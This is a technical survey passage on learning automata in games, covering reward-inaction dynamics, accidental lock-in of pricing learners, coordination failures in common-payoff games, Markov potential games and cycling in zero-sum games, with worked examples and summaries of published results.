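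Few games of practical interest have a potential function, and *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (Chasparis, 2017) treats this as the main weakness of the approach. Even when a game has one, proving that learners avoid mixed equilibria requires further conditions on the function's second derivatives. Chasparis considers these conditions practically impossible to check with more than two players.

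### The two sellers under reward-inaction

With two actions, the replicator equation reduces to x(1 − x) times the difference between their expected payoffs. For the sellers that difference is always −0.25, so

dx/dt = −0.25 x (1 − x)

A's probability of pricing high falls whatever B does, and B's falls whatever A does. Starting from even odds, the solution is x(t) = 1/(1 + e^(0.25t)). With b = 0.01, 1,000 plays correspond to 10 units of time, by which point the probability has fallen to 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08.

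| Plays (b = 0.01) | Probability of the high price | Average payoff per seller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 2,000 | 0.007 | 0.25 |

Individual runs vary around these values. If payoffs are given as random rewards of 0 or 1, about two-thirds of runs should be between 0.05 and 0.11 after 1,000 plays.

The decline is slow when the sellers start out almost certain to choose the high price. The probability of choosing it takes about 880 plays to fall from 0.9 to one half, and about 1,840 to fall there from 0.99. For a few hundred plays, sellers who started at 0.99 would charge high and almost steady prices, although both were on their way to the low price. High prices during training are thus weak evidence about where this kind of learner ends up.

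Norman (2023), in *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design*, simulated two Cross learners choosing among sixteen pricing rules, each of which sets a firm's next price according to what both firms did last time. The payoff was the long-run average from playing one rule against the other in a prisoner's dilemma that paid 0.4 each for cooperation, 0.2 each for defection, and 0.5 to the defector and 0.1 to the cooperator when only one defected. With a step size of 0.01, nearly all the probability ended up on a collusive rule, which cooperates only if both firms cooperated last time. This outcome agrees with the theorem because, as Norman reports, two firms that both use this rule are in equilibrium in the game between rules. Cross learning therefore can lead to collusion when the actions are strategies that respond to past prices, even though it leads to low prices when the actions are the prices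 themselves.

Norman reads the result as a sign of how easily algorithms collude. But two copies of the winning rule keep prices high only if they start from mutual cooperation. From random starting histories, they earned little more than a quarter of the extra profit available. Norman's theory also doesn't explain why the learners selected this equilibrium over the others.

He then designed a tax that makes total welfare the potential function. Each firm pays an amount equal to the harm that its pricing rule does to the other firm and to consumers. If welfare has a suitable shape, Cross learners with small steps move towards its maximum. With the tax, most of the probability moved to the rule that always defects, and the chance that both firms chose the collusive rule fell to 0.012.

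### Locking in by luck

Norman ran the untaxed simulation 100 times at each of three step sizes, with 50,000 rounds per run. With a step size of 0.01, the learners almost always reached an equilibrium. With a step size of 1, they often ended up on combinations of rules that were not equilibria, which are unstable according to the third part of the 1994 theorem.

The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers a fixed length of time as the step shrinks. Norman repeats a caution from Börgers and Sarin that the approximation holds at any finite time but not over an infinite one. If the step is fixed instead and the learners play forever, chance can take them away from the path of the mean dynamics.

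The sellers' game shows how. Suppose both start at even odds and happen to price high on the first play. Each receives 0.75, and each one's probability of pricing low shrinks by the factor 1 − 0.75b. If they price high again, it shrinks by the same factor again. After k such plays, each seller prices high with probability 1 − 0.5(1 − 0.75b)^k. The chance that both do so on every play, from the first one onwards, is therefore

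P = [1 − 0.5]² × [1 − 0.5(1 − 0.75b)]² × [1 − 0.5(1 − 0.75b)²]² × …

This infinite product is above zero, even though every factor is below 1, because the probabilities of pricing low form a geometric series with a finite sum. With b = 0.5, they are 0.5, 0.31, 0.20, 0.12 and so on, which add up to 1.33. The product for one seller is then about 0.197. Its square is 0.039, so there is about a 4% chance that neither seller ever tries the low price.

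| Step size | Starting probability of the high price | Chance that both price high for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 in ten million |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | about one in a trillion |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 6.9% |

These figures are for a fixed payoff of 0.75. If the sellers instead receive 1 on three plays out of four, the first two rows become 4.4% and about three in ten million. All the figures are lower bounds on the chance of ending at the high price, since the sellers can also lock in there after some early undercutting.

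The chance of accidental lock-in depends on how far the sellers are from certainty relative to the size of their step. When the distance equals one step, as in the third and fifth rows, the chance is about 7% whatever the step size. When sellers start from even odds and take small steps, the chance is negligible. Accidental lock-in is therefore a serious explanation of high prices only for learners that take large steps or have already been trained to price high nearly all the time. Prices that arose this way would be collusive only in outcome.

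Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size*, proved a general version, assuming that all payoffs are positive and that the step size times any payoff is below 1. From any starting point, the players then have a positive chance of never changing their actions, and with probability 1 they end up repeating a single combination of actions forever. That combination need not be a Nash equilibrium. In November 2025, Chasparis restated this problem and added that limiting payoffs to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't remove it. He also extended the lock-in result to payoffs with bounded noise, for a learning rule that includes an aspiration level.

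The sellers' table contains a payoff of zero, so it falls just outside the assumption. The one difference this makes is that the pair can't lock into a state where one seller prices high and the other low, because the undercut seller receives no reinforcement for its high price. If that seller's payoff were even 0.01, the pair could lock into this state too.

### Ways out: shrinking steps, trembles and mutation

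One remedy is to make the step shrink fast enough as play goes on. Chasparis discusses a rule by the economist Brian Arthur in which the step at play t is 1/(ct^ν + u), where u is the payoff just received and c and ν are constants. He cites a proof by Posch (1997) that this rule avoids non-Nash combinations of pure actions if ν = 1 and c is larger than every payoff.

The lock-in calculation explains why. While the players repeat one combination, the probability that a player tries something else falls roughly as t^(−u/c). If c is larger than u, the sum of these probabilities is infinite, and the player is certain to try another action eventually. If ν is below 1, the steps shrink more slowly, so the probabilities fall much faster and their sum is finite, which makes lock-in possible again. Lamberton and colleagues' safe step for a single learner, 1/(n + 1), follows the same pattern.

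Safety of this kind slows learning. If the mean dynamics are a fair guide, sellers who start with even odds of pricing high and use the step 1/(n + 1) would still price high about 17% of the time after 1,000 plays and about 3% of the time after a million.

Trembles are a second remedy. In the perturbed learning automata that Chasparis studies, each player ignores its probabilities on a small fraction λ of plays and picks an action completely at random. The players then cannot stay at any one combination of actions forever, but as λ goes to zero, they spend almost all their time at combinations of pure actions. The combinations that keep a positive share of the time in this limit are called stochastically stable states.

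Suppose both sellers have locked into the high price and A trembles to the low one. A receives 1, so its probability of pricing low jumps from zero to b. Each further low price adds about b to this probability, and each high price multiplies it by 1 − 0.75b. For small b, the chance that this probability falls back to zero is e^(−θ), where θ ≈ 0.61 solves 0.75θ = 1 − e^(−θ). A therefore locks into the low price with a probability of about 45%, however small b is. B then earns nothing from its high price, so after its own first tremble to the low price it moves there too. A seller that trembles to the high price while its rival prices low receives nothing, so its probabilities don't change.

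If the sellers tremble on one play in a thousand, high prices last about 2,200 plays on average before they start to break down. A single tremble never restores them, so trembling sellers spend nearly all their time at the low price. Reward-inaction learners can therefore sustain accidental collusion only if they stop experimenting altogether.

Chasparis gives a method for finding the stochastically stable states of any game with positive payoffs. He assigns each one-player change of action a resistance, equal to 1 divided by the product of the step size and the payoff that the player gets after the change. The stable states are those that the players can reach from all other states with the least total resistance. The method also selects the low price in the sellers' game, after a small constant is added to every payoff.

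The resistance formula is questionable because it assumes that a change succeeds only if the player repeats the new action on every play after the tremble. Such an unbroken run is very unlikely when steps are small, and an action with a higher payoff can also take over gradually, as A's low price does 45% of the time. The two calculations give the same result for the sellers, but the method may give the wrong result when used to choose between several equilibria.

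Chasparis uses the method to prove that in coordination games only Nash equilibria are stochastically stable, for any number of players and without requiring a potential function. His definition of a coordination game is demanding, because no player may lose when another switches to its best reply. Price competition doesn't meet this definition, since undercutting hurts the rival. A follow-up, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025), adds aspiration levels to cover weakly acyclic games, a broader class.

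Bauer and colleagues use a gentler version of the same idea. On every play, their rule also pulls each player's probabilities slightly towards a fixed mixture of all the actions, as mutation does in a population. This keeps every action in use and can make mixed equilibria stable, but the learners settle only near an equilibrium. In the sellers' game, with an even mixture and a mutation strength of 0.05 (the value in most of the experiments), the mean dynamics come to rest where each seller prices high 9% of the time. With a strength of 0.005, the figure is 1%. Weaker mutation therefore brings the learners closer to equilibrium, but they take longer to approach it.

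## Proofs and simulations for common-payoff games: reaching the collective optimum

When the two sellers drift to the low price, their potential function rises while their profits fall. This can't happen in a common-payoff game, where all players receive the same payoff after each play. The potential function is then the expected payoff, so the expected payoff rises along the mean dynamics. Except from a few finely balanced starting points, the team stops at a combination of actions that no member can improve alone.

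Suppose one person owns both sellers and rewards each pricing program with half of their combined profit. Each program then receives 0.75 if both price high, 0.5 if they differ and 0.25 if both price low. Pricing high now earns a program 0.25 more than pricing low, whatever the other program does, so the mean dynamics are the exact reverse of those for separate owners. From even odds and with a step size of 0.01, the probability of pricing high is 0.92 after 1,000 plays, compared with 0.08 for separate owners. The outcome is again collusive, although neither program uses a collusive strategy.

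Pooling works this well because the pooled game has only one equilibrium. Many common-payoff games have several, and in those games the team may converge to a poor one.

### Why a team can settle for less

Take two players who both receive 0.9 if they both choose their first action, 0.6 if they both choose their second, and 0.1 if they differ. If the partner chooses the first action with probability y, a player expects 0.1 + 0.8y from the first action and 0.6 − 0.5y from the second. A player's own probability x of the first action therefore follows

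dx/dt = x (1 − x) (1.3y − 0.5)

The bracket is zero at y = 5/13, or about 0.385. If both players start by choosing the first action with probability 0.3, the bracket equals −0.11, so both drift towards the second action and end with a payoff of 0.6. With a step size of 0.01, the probability of the first action falls to 0.05 in about 770 plays.

The team never does anything that lowers its expected payoff. When both players choose the first action with the same probability x, that payoff is 1.3x² − x + 0.6, which is 0.417 at x = 0.3 and 0.408 at the dividing line. A team starting at x = 0.3 would therefore have to lower its expected payoff before it could reach 0.9. Switching one player at a time doesn't help either, because a player who switches alone from the 0.6 pair gets 0.1.

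When the players start with different probabilities, the dividing line is a curve. If one starts at 0.3, the other has to start above about 0.47 for the pair to reach 0.9. Two players who start at even odds reach it, but starting at even odds doesn't guarantee success in every game, as a three-action game below shows.

Rodríguez, Vrancx and colleagues (2016), in *A reinforcement learning approach to coordinate exploration with limited communication*, demonstrated the same problem with learners that choose from a continuous range of actions. Each learner keeps a probability curve over the range. After a reward, it adds a bell-shaped bump centred on the action it took, higher for a larger reward, and rescales the curve. In their two-player test, the best combination had a narrow reward peak in the middle of the range, and two poorer combinations near the corners had wide peaks. With bumps of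 width 0.04, half of the 100 runs ended at one corner and half at the other. With a width of 0.007, all of them found the best combination. A wide bump spreads an action's reward over neighbouring actions, which blurs narrow peaks. Rodríguez and colleagues don't recommend very narrow bumps, because they make learning much slower, and these runs already took 30,000 plays.

### The Goore game with reward-inaction players

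*Solution of Goore game using modules of stochastic learning automata* (Thathachar and Arvind, 1997) analysed reward-inaction players in the Goore game, where the shared payoff depends only on how many players say yes. Let g(m) be the expected payoff when m players say yes. If g(m) is higher than both g(m − 1) and g(m + 1), any player who switches alone lowers the expected payoff, so every combination with m yeses is a strict Nash equilibrium and therefore, by the general theorem, stable.

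Sastry and colleagues had left open whether mixed equilibria could attract learners. Thathachar and Arvind showed that they can't in the Goore game. Near a mixed equilibrium, a player's advantage from saying yes depends on the other players' probabilities but not on the player's own. The rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink therefore sum to zero, so some disturbance must grow. The same happens in the two-player example, where a disturbance that moves both players the same way from the mixed equilibrium grows at a rate of about 0.31, and one that moves them in opposite directions shrinks at that rate. The stable points are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria in pure actions.

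With a single-peaked payoff, every stable point is a collective optimum. There may be many of these optima, and the players only have to reach one. With 16 players and a best count of five, for example, 4,368 combinations are equally good.

Thathachar and Arvind simulated such a game with a noisy payoff that peaked when about 30% of the players said yes. Each player started out equally likely to say yes or no. For each group size, the table shows the largest step size at which none of 20 runs ended with the wrong number of players saying yes, and the average number of plays until every player chose one action with probability close to 1.

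| Players | Best number of yeses | Step size | Plays, one learner per player | Plays, 32 copies per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 84 | 21 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.01 | 12,025 | 459 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.005 | 61,279 | 1,713 |

Learning took 143 times as long with eight players as with four. The smaller step accounts for a factor of 20. The remaining factor of about 7 is how much longer the larger group took when time is measured in the units of the mean dynamics. The steps may also be less safe than they look, since 20 runs without an error are compatible with an error rate above 10%.

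The last column comes from a parallel version. Each player becomes a module of 32 learners that share one probability of saying yes but choose separately. The first learners of all modules play one game together, the second learners play another, and so on. The shared probability then rises if the yeses earned a larger fraction of the module's total payoff than that probability. Because the update averages over many games, luck matters less and the module can take larger steps. (The last column uses step sizes of 1, 0.3 and 0.16.)

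This saves time but hardly reduces the total number of games played. With 16 players, 32 copies play 1,713 rounds each, or about 54,800 games in total, compared with 61,279 for single learners. With eight players the total is higher than for single learners, and with four it is eight times as high. The method suits an engineer who can run 32 identical systems side by side, which sellers in a single market can't do.

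A second test used a payoff with two peaks, 2(x − 0.3)², where x is the share of yeses. The expected payoff is 0.18 if nobody says yes and 0.98 if everybody does. Thathachar and Arvind counted both ends as correct, so their figures (23, 188 and 808 plays for single learners in the three group sizes) measure how fast the groups settled, but not how often they settled on the better end. Starting from even odds probably helped the groups reach the better end, because the mean dynamics lead from there to unanimous yes. A group of 16 that started with a probability of yes below about 0.29 would instead drift to unanimous no and earn less than a fifth as much.

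A second peak is less of a problem for Tsetlin's automata because they never settle permanently and can still leave the lower peak. Reward-inaction players settle much sooner and then stay there.

### Remedies and their costs

A team can lock by chance into a combination of actions that isn't an equilibrium, or it can settle at an equilibrium that is worse than another. A remedy for one of these failures may not fix the other.

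In an example from *Perturbed Learning Automata in Potential Games* (Chasparis, Shamma and Rantzer, 2011), both players get 4 if they both choose A, 3 if they both choose B, and 2 if they differ. Reward-inaction players can lock in to a mismatch, so the paper adds trembles to the rule, but only for a player whose largest action probability is close to 1. With suitably shrinking steps, players end up close to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1 in common-payoff games and in some congestion games. But both matching pairs in the example are equilibria, and nothing in the rule favours the pair that gives 4 over the pair that gives 3.

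A pursuit automaton keeps a running average of the payoff from each action and moves its probabilities towards the action with the highest average, whatever the latest payoff was. A single lucky payoff hardly changes an average, so the automaton can safely adjust its probabilities in larger steps.

In a game, the outcome depends heavily on whether players average rewards for each combination of actions or only for each of their own actions. In the 0.9/0.6/0.1 game, two players who start at 0.3 both choose the first action on 9% of plays. If each sees the other's choices and keeps an average for every pair of actions, a hundred plays give about nine samples of the best pair, and both can tell that it pays 0.9. If each keeps averages only for its own two actions, these come out at about 0.34 and 0.45, and both pursue the second action, as reward-inaction players would. Joint averages solve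 the problem, but every player must observe all the others, and the table grows quickly. With ten players and two actions each, every player needs 1,024 entries instead of two.

*Decentralized Indirect Methods for Learning Automata Games* (2011) gives a pursuit rule that uses only a player's own actions, and proves that it converges in common-payoff and zero-sum games. The proof has to account for each player's averages tracking values that change as the other players learn. The paper also covers partial communication, where only some automata exchange information. A related thesis, *Decentralized and Partially Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the method needs much less memory and time than the centralized version. The separate averages still lack information about joint actions. The thesis also applies the method to object tracking and watershed management.

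In *Learning the global maximum with parameterized learning automata*, Thathachar and Phansalkar (1995) added random noise to a rule that otherwise climbs towards higher payoffs. For small steps, the learners then follow the Langevin equation, which physicists use to describe a particle moved by both a force and random heat motion. Over a long time, the learners visit a point with expected payoff F in proportion to e^(2F/s), where s is the variance of the noise per unit of time. They therefore visit the highest peak most often, and they still need no information about each other.

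Weaker noise favors the better pair more strongly, but it also makes the team slower to leave the worse one. Ignoring differences in the widths of the peaks, the 0.9 pair would be about 400 times as common as the 0.6 pair with noise of s = 0.1, and about 160,000 times as common with s = 0.05. But to leave the 0.6 pair, the team has to cross the dip at 0.408, and the waiting time grows like e^(2 × 0.192/s). Halving the noise from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the wait nearly 50 times as long. A designer can start with strong noise and reduce it, but reducing it too fast leaves the team on whichever peak it occupies at the time.

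**Coordinated exploration.** In *Exploring selfish reinforcement learning in repeated games with stochastic rewards*, Verbeeck, Nowé and colleagues (2007) divide play into phases so that independent learners can search together. In each phase, the players learn separately until each settles on an action. They then record the average payoff, temporarily drop the actions they settled on, and start again with the remaining ones. At the end, they return to the best combination of actions they found.

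The climbing game, a standard test, shows why this helps. Both players receive the payoff in the table.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Second** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Third** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

When both players choose each of their three actions with equal probability, the first action averages −6.3 for either player because it can yield −30 as well as the best payoff, 11. Both players drift to their third action, which yields 5. The row player then finds that the second action yields 6, the column player follows, and they stop at 7. Rodríguez and colleagues describe a case in which both players drop their second action, leaving four combinations, none of which yields −30. With equal probabilities, the first action now averages 5.5 and the third 2.5, so the players move to the combination that yields 11.

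With two players, dropping actions can't eliminate the optimum. If the combination they settled on had included one player's part of a better optimum, the other player could have reached that optimum by switching alone. This no longer holds with three or more players, because two of them may have to switch together while a third keeps its action. A team then has to try dropping different sets of actions.

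*Evolutionary game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Tuyls and Nowé, 2005) summarizes a comparison of several methods on four small games, including the climbing game. Players who explored in phases reached the best outcome in every game, provided each phase was long enough. However, the phase length must be set in advance, and visiting one equilibrium after another is slow. Another method, which favours actions that often produce their highest payoff, was faster and always succeeded in common-payoff games, but it had trouble when the payoffs themselves were random. "Optimistic" learners, who update only when a payoff is better than expected, had the same trouble. If payoffs are random rewards of 0 or 1, every action sooner or later produces a 1, and these learners can no longer tell the actions apart.

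Verbeeck and colleagues write that their learners find the optimum of a common-payoff game without communication, while Rodríguez and colleagues mention a communication protocol for the exclusions. In both cases the players have to change phase together, and two sellers who bought unrelated pricing programs would have no shared schedule for doing so.

### Controllers of one Markov chain

In one important case, a team of simple learners needs none of these remedies. Wheeler and Narendra (1986), in *Decentralized learning in finite Markov chains*, studied a system that moves at random among a finite number of states. Each state has its own learner, which chooses an action whenever the system is there. The action affects the immediate reward and the next state, but no learner knows the transition probabilities or the rewards. They proved that if the learners update in small enough steps, they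 converge to the policy (the list of actions, one for each state) with the highest long-run average reward.

This is a common-payoff game, so why is there no poor equilibrium? The reason lies in how a change of policy affects the average reward. Suppose the current policy earns g per step and a new one earns g′. Then

g′ − g = sum over states s of w′(s) × A(s)

Here w′(s) is the share of time that the system spends in state s under the new policy. A(s) is the advantage, including later effects, of taking the new action once in that state and then returning to the old policy. If only one learner changes its action, the sum has a single term. So if no learner can raise the payoff alone, and the system keeps visiting every state under every policy, every A(s) must be zero or negative. When several learners change at once, the sum contains the same values of A(s) with positive weights, so the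 payoff still can't rise. In the 0.9/0.6/0.1 game, two changes that each lower the payoff by 0.5 alone raise it by 0.3 together, which is impossible when the learners act in different states.

The argument fails if several agents act in the same state, since their choices can clash as in any other common-payoff game. Tilak and Mukhopadhyay assigned one automaton to each agent in each state and allowed communication only among automata in the same state, which is where the formula implies it is needed. If the automata in each state choose jointly, they act like a single learner and the original argument applies.

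### Markov potential games

Recent work in reinforcement learning drops the common payoff but keeps the potential function. In a Markov game, several players act in each state, and their joint actions determine everyone's rewards and the next state. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov games that have a potential function for whole policies. This function tracks the change in a player's long-run payoff whenever that player alone changes policy.

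A Markov game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if the game in each state has a potential function, because a player who changes policy also changes how often the others visit each state. Conversely, a Markov potential game may contain states in which the players' immediate interests are directly opposed.

Leonardos and colleagues proved that players who independently follow policy gradients reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the accuracy required. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) describes this rule. Each player shifts probability towards actions with a higher long-run payoff, averaged over what the others currently do, and shifts it more in states that the game visits often. Convergence can be very slow. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*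 (2021) covers a variant that was faster in experiments and converges to an equilibrium with a small fixed step size. In a game with one state, this variant approaches the replicator equation as the step size shrinks, so it is closely related to reward-inaction.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved a faster convergence bound in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*. Reducing the remaining error to a tenth takes about ten times as many steps under their bound, compared with a hundred times as many under the earlier one. The result assumes that an oracle gives each player the exact long-run value of its policy. A learning automaton gets only one noisy payoff at a time, so the number of steps in the theorem is a poor guide to the number of plays in a market.

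Three papers from 2026 study less convenient settings. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* covers players who see only part of the state. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* allows the potential function to be wrong by up to α. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* covers players who each move through a separate chain that they don't know in advance.

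Most of these results guarantee only a Nash equilibrium. The 0.9/0.6/0.1 game is a Markov potential game with a single state, and players who stop at 0.6 satisfy the theorems. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* gives what its authors believe are the first guarantees that independent learners reach the team optimum in common-interest games with changing states. The learners don't see each other's actions, but they observe the full state, and they hold their policies fixed for long stretches to measure them before trying new ones.

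## Proofs for opposed interests: saddle points, mixed equilibria and cycles

In a common-payoff game, every player's learning raises the same expected payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Lakshmivarahan (1981), in *Two Person Zero-Sum Sequential Stochastic Games with Imperfect and Incomplete Information*, describes how automata play such a game. On each play, one player receives a reward and the other a penalty, with probabilities that depend on both actions. (With rewards of 1 and penalties of 0 the payoffs add up to 1, which makes no difference to the analysis.)

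Some of these games have a saddle point, which is a Nash equilibrium in pure actions. In the others, one of the players has a reason to switch whichever pair of actions they choose, so the only equilibrium is mixed, with each player choosing at random in certain proportions. Reward-inaction learners do well in games with a saddle point and badly in games without one.

### Games with a saddle point

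The table gives A's probability of winning in a test game from *Solving Two-person Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information using Learning Automata*, by Yazidi, Silvestre and Oommen. B wins whenever A doesn't.

| | B's first action | B's second action |
|---|---|---|
| **A's first action** | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **A's second action** | 0.35 | 0.9 |

The saddle point is the pair of first actions, because either player would win less often by switching alone. A's better action depends on what B does, but B's first action is better for B whatever A does. B therefore settles on it, and A then faces a nearly fixed environment. In every game with two actions per player and a strict saddle point, at least one player has an action that is better whatever the other does.

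With more actions, the proof instead uses the product of A's and B's probabilities of playing their saddle-point actions. Under the mean dynamics, this product grows at a rate equal to A's expected payoff from playing its saddle-point action against B's current mixture, minus A's expected payoff from playing its current mixture against B's saddle-point action. The first payoff is at least the value of the game (A's expected payoff at the equilibrium) and the second is at most that value, so the product keeps growing until both players are at the saddle point.

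Viswanathan and Narendra's *Games of Stochastic Automata* (1974) showed that automata attain the value of a game with a saddle point. Lakshmivarahan and Narendra's *Learning Algorithms for Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information* (1981) gives conditions under which both players settle on their saddle-point actions with a probability as close to 1 as desired. For reward-inaction, the step must be small so that the players are unlikely to lock into other actions by chance. In the 1974 paper's simulations of games without a saddle point, A's expected payoff oscillated around the value.

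### Matching pennies

The simplest game without a saddle point is matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and A wins if the coins match while B wins if they differ. Let x and y be the probabilities that A and B show heads. A wins with probability y if it shows heads and 1 − y if it shows tails, a difference of 2y − 1. For B, the difference is 1 − 2x. The mean dynamics are therefore

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

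dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads and tails with equal probability. If B shows heads more than half the time, A moves towards heads. B then moves towards tails, and A follows.

To find out whether this chase ever ends, take the product H = x(1 − x)y(1 − y). It equals 1/16 at the equilibrium and 0 whenever either player is certain of its action. Its growth rate is

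(1 − 2x)(2y − 1) + (2x − 1)(2y − 1) = 0

H therefore never changes, and x and y follow a closed loop. If they start at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, both keep swinging between 0.8 and 0.2. A small loop takes 4π, or about 12.6, units of time.

Actual learners move in random jumps, which push them off the loop. Only the winner updates on each play. If x changes by Δx, then x(1 − x) changes by (1 − 2x)Δx − (Δx)². On average, the first terms for the two players cancel, as they do in the mean dynamics. The squared terms always reduce H, and their average over the four possible outcomes is a reduction of exactly b²H per play, wherever the players are.

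| Step size | Plays per small loop | Plays until the expected H has halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 126 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 1,257 | 6,931 |
| 0.001 | 12,566 | 693,147 |

A smaller step lets the players complete more loops before they drift outwards, but does not stop the drift. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, prove a similar result for a wide family of continuous-time learning rules, whose noise-free versions include the replicator equation. In zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, noise moves the players towards the boundary on average. In any game, each player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time, however weak the noise.

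Near the edge in matching pennies, A becomes more certain of heads each time it wins with heads, while B gets no rewards and doesn't change. B is therefore sure to try tails eventually and will then move towards it. Suppose A, with a step size of 0.01, had a 10% probability of tails and then won 1,000 times in a row with heads. Its probability of tails is now about 0.000004, so once B has switched, A needs around 230,000 plays on average to try tails. By then, B's probability of heads has about a thousand zeros after the decimal point. In theory the players keep moving from corner to corner, staying longer each time, but a computer soon rounds one of the probabilities to 0 and that learner is stuck. If each player sometimes wins at every corner, as in most of the published examples, the pair can get stuck at a corner even without rounding.

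Yazidi and colleagues ran reward-inaction on a game whose only equilibrium is mixed and found probabilities of exactly 1 after about 6.8 million plays. They give the step size as 0.00001, but with steps that small, noise would hardly have moved the learners off their starting loop in that many plays. The run probably began very close to an edge or used a larger step than reported.

### Cycling with shrinking steps

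Noise has less effect if the steps shrink. In *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm*, Posch (1994) studied a version of Arthur's rule that uses urns. Each player chooses an action by drawing a ball from an urn, then adds balls of the same type in proportion to the payoff. The player then rescales the contents so that the urn holds n balls at play n. For a payoff of 1, this is reward-inaction with a step of 1/(n + 1).

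In matching pennies, the expected H then falls by a fraction 1/(n + 1)² on each play. These fractions have a finite sum, and over an endless game they only halve the expected H. Posch (1997) proved the general result for positive payoffs and two actions per player in *Cycling in a stochastic learning algorithm for normal form games*. If the game has no strict equilibrium, the learners have a positive chance of circling the mixed equilibrium forever. If they don't circle it, they converge to it or to the boundary. If the game has strict equilibria, the learners converge to the set of Nash equilibria. This was still partly a conjecture in 1994.

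The cycles would be almost impossible to observe. With these step sizes, time in the mean dynamics grows like the logarithm of the number of plays, so each small loop multiplies the number of plays by about 290,000. A loop that begins at play 10 ends near play 2.9 million, and the next ends near play 820 billion. Posch simulated individual plays only up to ten million and continued his curves with the differential equation. He also notes that the players' average behaviour can't be expected to settle, because the latest part of a cycle outweighs everything before it.

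### Penalties and anchors

In 1982, Lakshmivarahan and Narendra published a remedy, the small-penalty rule, under which a penalty lowers the probability p of the chosen action by εbp. A single penalty therefore lowers a probability of 1 to 1 − εb, and in a zero-sum game one of the players receives a penalty on every play. So the players can always leave the corners, which are absorbing under reward-inaction, and their long-run behaviour doesn't depend on the starting point.

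In matching pennies, the penalties add ε[(1 − x)²y − x²(1 − y)] to dx/dt, with a matching term for B. The added term is zero at the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, it shrinks the players' distance from it at the rate ε, which turns the loops into an inward spiral. Lakshmivarahan states the general result that if the penalty step is small enough compared with the reward step, the players' expected strategies come as close to the optimal ones as desired, whether or not the game has a saddle point.

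The guarantee covers only the expected strategy, as Lu and Schwartz's *Decentralized Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* points out for rules of this type. In matching pennies, each player's probability fluctuates around one half with a standard deviation of roughly √(b/(16ε)), where b is the reward step. For ε = 0.1, this is 0.08 when b = 0.01 and 0.025 when b = 0.001. If b is as large as ε, the estimate is 0.25, so the probabilities vary over most of their range. A designer therefore needs a small ε, so that the penalties don't shift the resting point much in less symmetric games, and a b much smaller than ε.

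Lu and Schwartz propose another remedy, the lagging anchor. Each player keeps a slow running average of its own probabilities and adds a pull towards that average to the reward-inaction update. The pull resists cycling but vanishes when the player's probabilities stop changing, so it doesn't move the equilibrium. They prove that in two-action zero-sum games with a strict saddle point or a mixed equilibrium, the mean dynamics are stable at the Nash equilibria and unstable at every other resting point. In matching pennies, the distance from the equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 3% per unit of time. But the corners, where both players use pure strategies, are still absorbing, so with a fixed step size the players can get stuck there by chance.

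### Artificial barriers

Yazidi and colleagues instead modify reward-inaction so that the probabilities stop short of 0 and 1. After a reward, the chosen action's probability moves a fraction b of the way towards p_max, for example 0.99, and the other action's probability moves the same fraction of the way towards p_min = 1 − p_max. In matching pennies, this barrier has much the same effect as a penalty term, and the players' probabilities spiral inwards at the rate p_min.

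The rule has the same weakness. In a test game with a mixed equilibrium and a step size of 0.001, the average strategy over the last tenth of a five-million-play run differed from the equilibrium by 0.009 with p_max = 0.99 and by 0.002 with p_max = 0.999. But the fluctuation estimate gives a standard deviation for a single play of about 0.08 with p_max = 0.99 and 0.25 with p_max = 0.999. The higher p_max therefore brings the average closer to the equilibrium but makes the players less likely to be near it at any given moment.

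Hassan and colleagues extended the scheme to two-player, two-action games that aren't zero-sum, and tested it on three kinds of game. They present the small-penalty rule as proved only for zero-sum games, although Yazidi and colleagues credit Xing and Chandramouli with extending it to other games in 2008.

With a step size of 0.0001, in a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, the average strategies came within about 0.02 of the equilibrium when p_max was 0.99 and within 0.003 when p_max was 0.998.

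In a game with one pure equilibrium, A should always choose its first action, but with p_max = 0.99 it settled on choosing it only 92% of the time. Near a pure equilibrium, this gap is roughly p_min times the payoff divided by the advantage of the better action. The gap is large here because the first action earns A only 0.1 more than the second, out of a payoff of 0.9. Raising p_max to 0.999 brought A to 99%.

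The third game has two pure equilibria. The learners usually went to the one nearer their starting point, and from even odds they reached each about half the time. A's printed payoff of 0.3 at the second equilibrium seems to be a misprint, since the reported resting points fit only if it is 0.2. If so, both players earn 0.3 at the first equilibrium and 0.2 at the second, and about half the runs from even odds ended at the one that was worse for both. Hassan and colleagues leave steering the learners towards the better equilibrium to future work.

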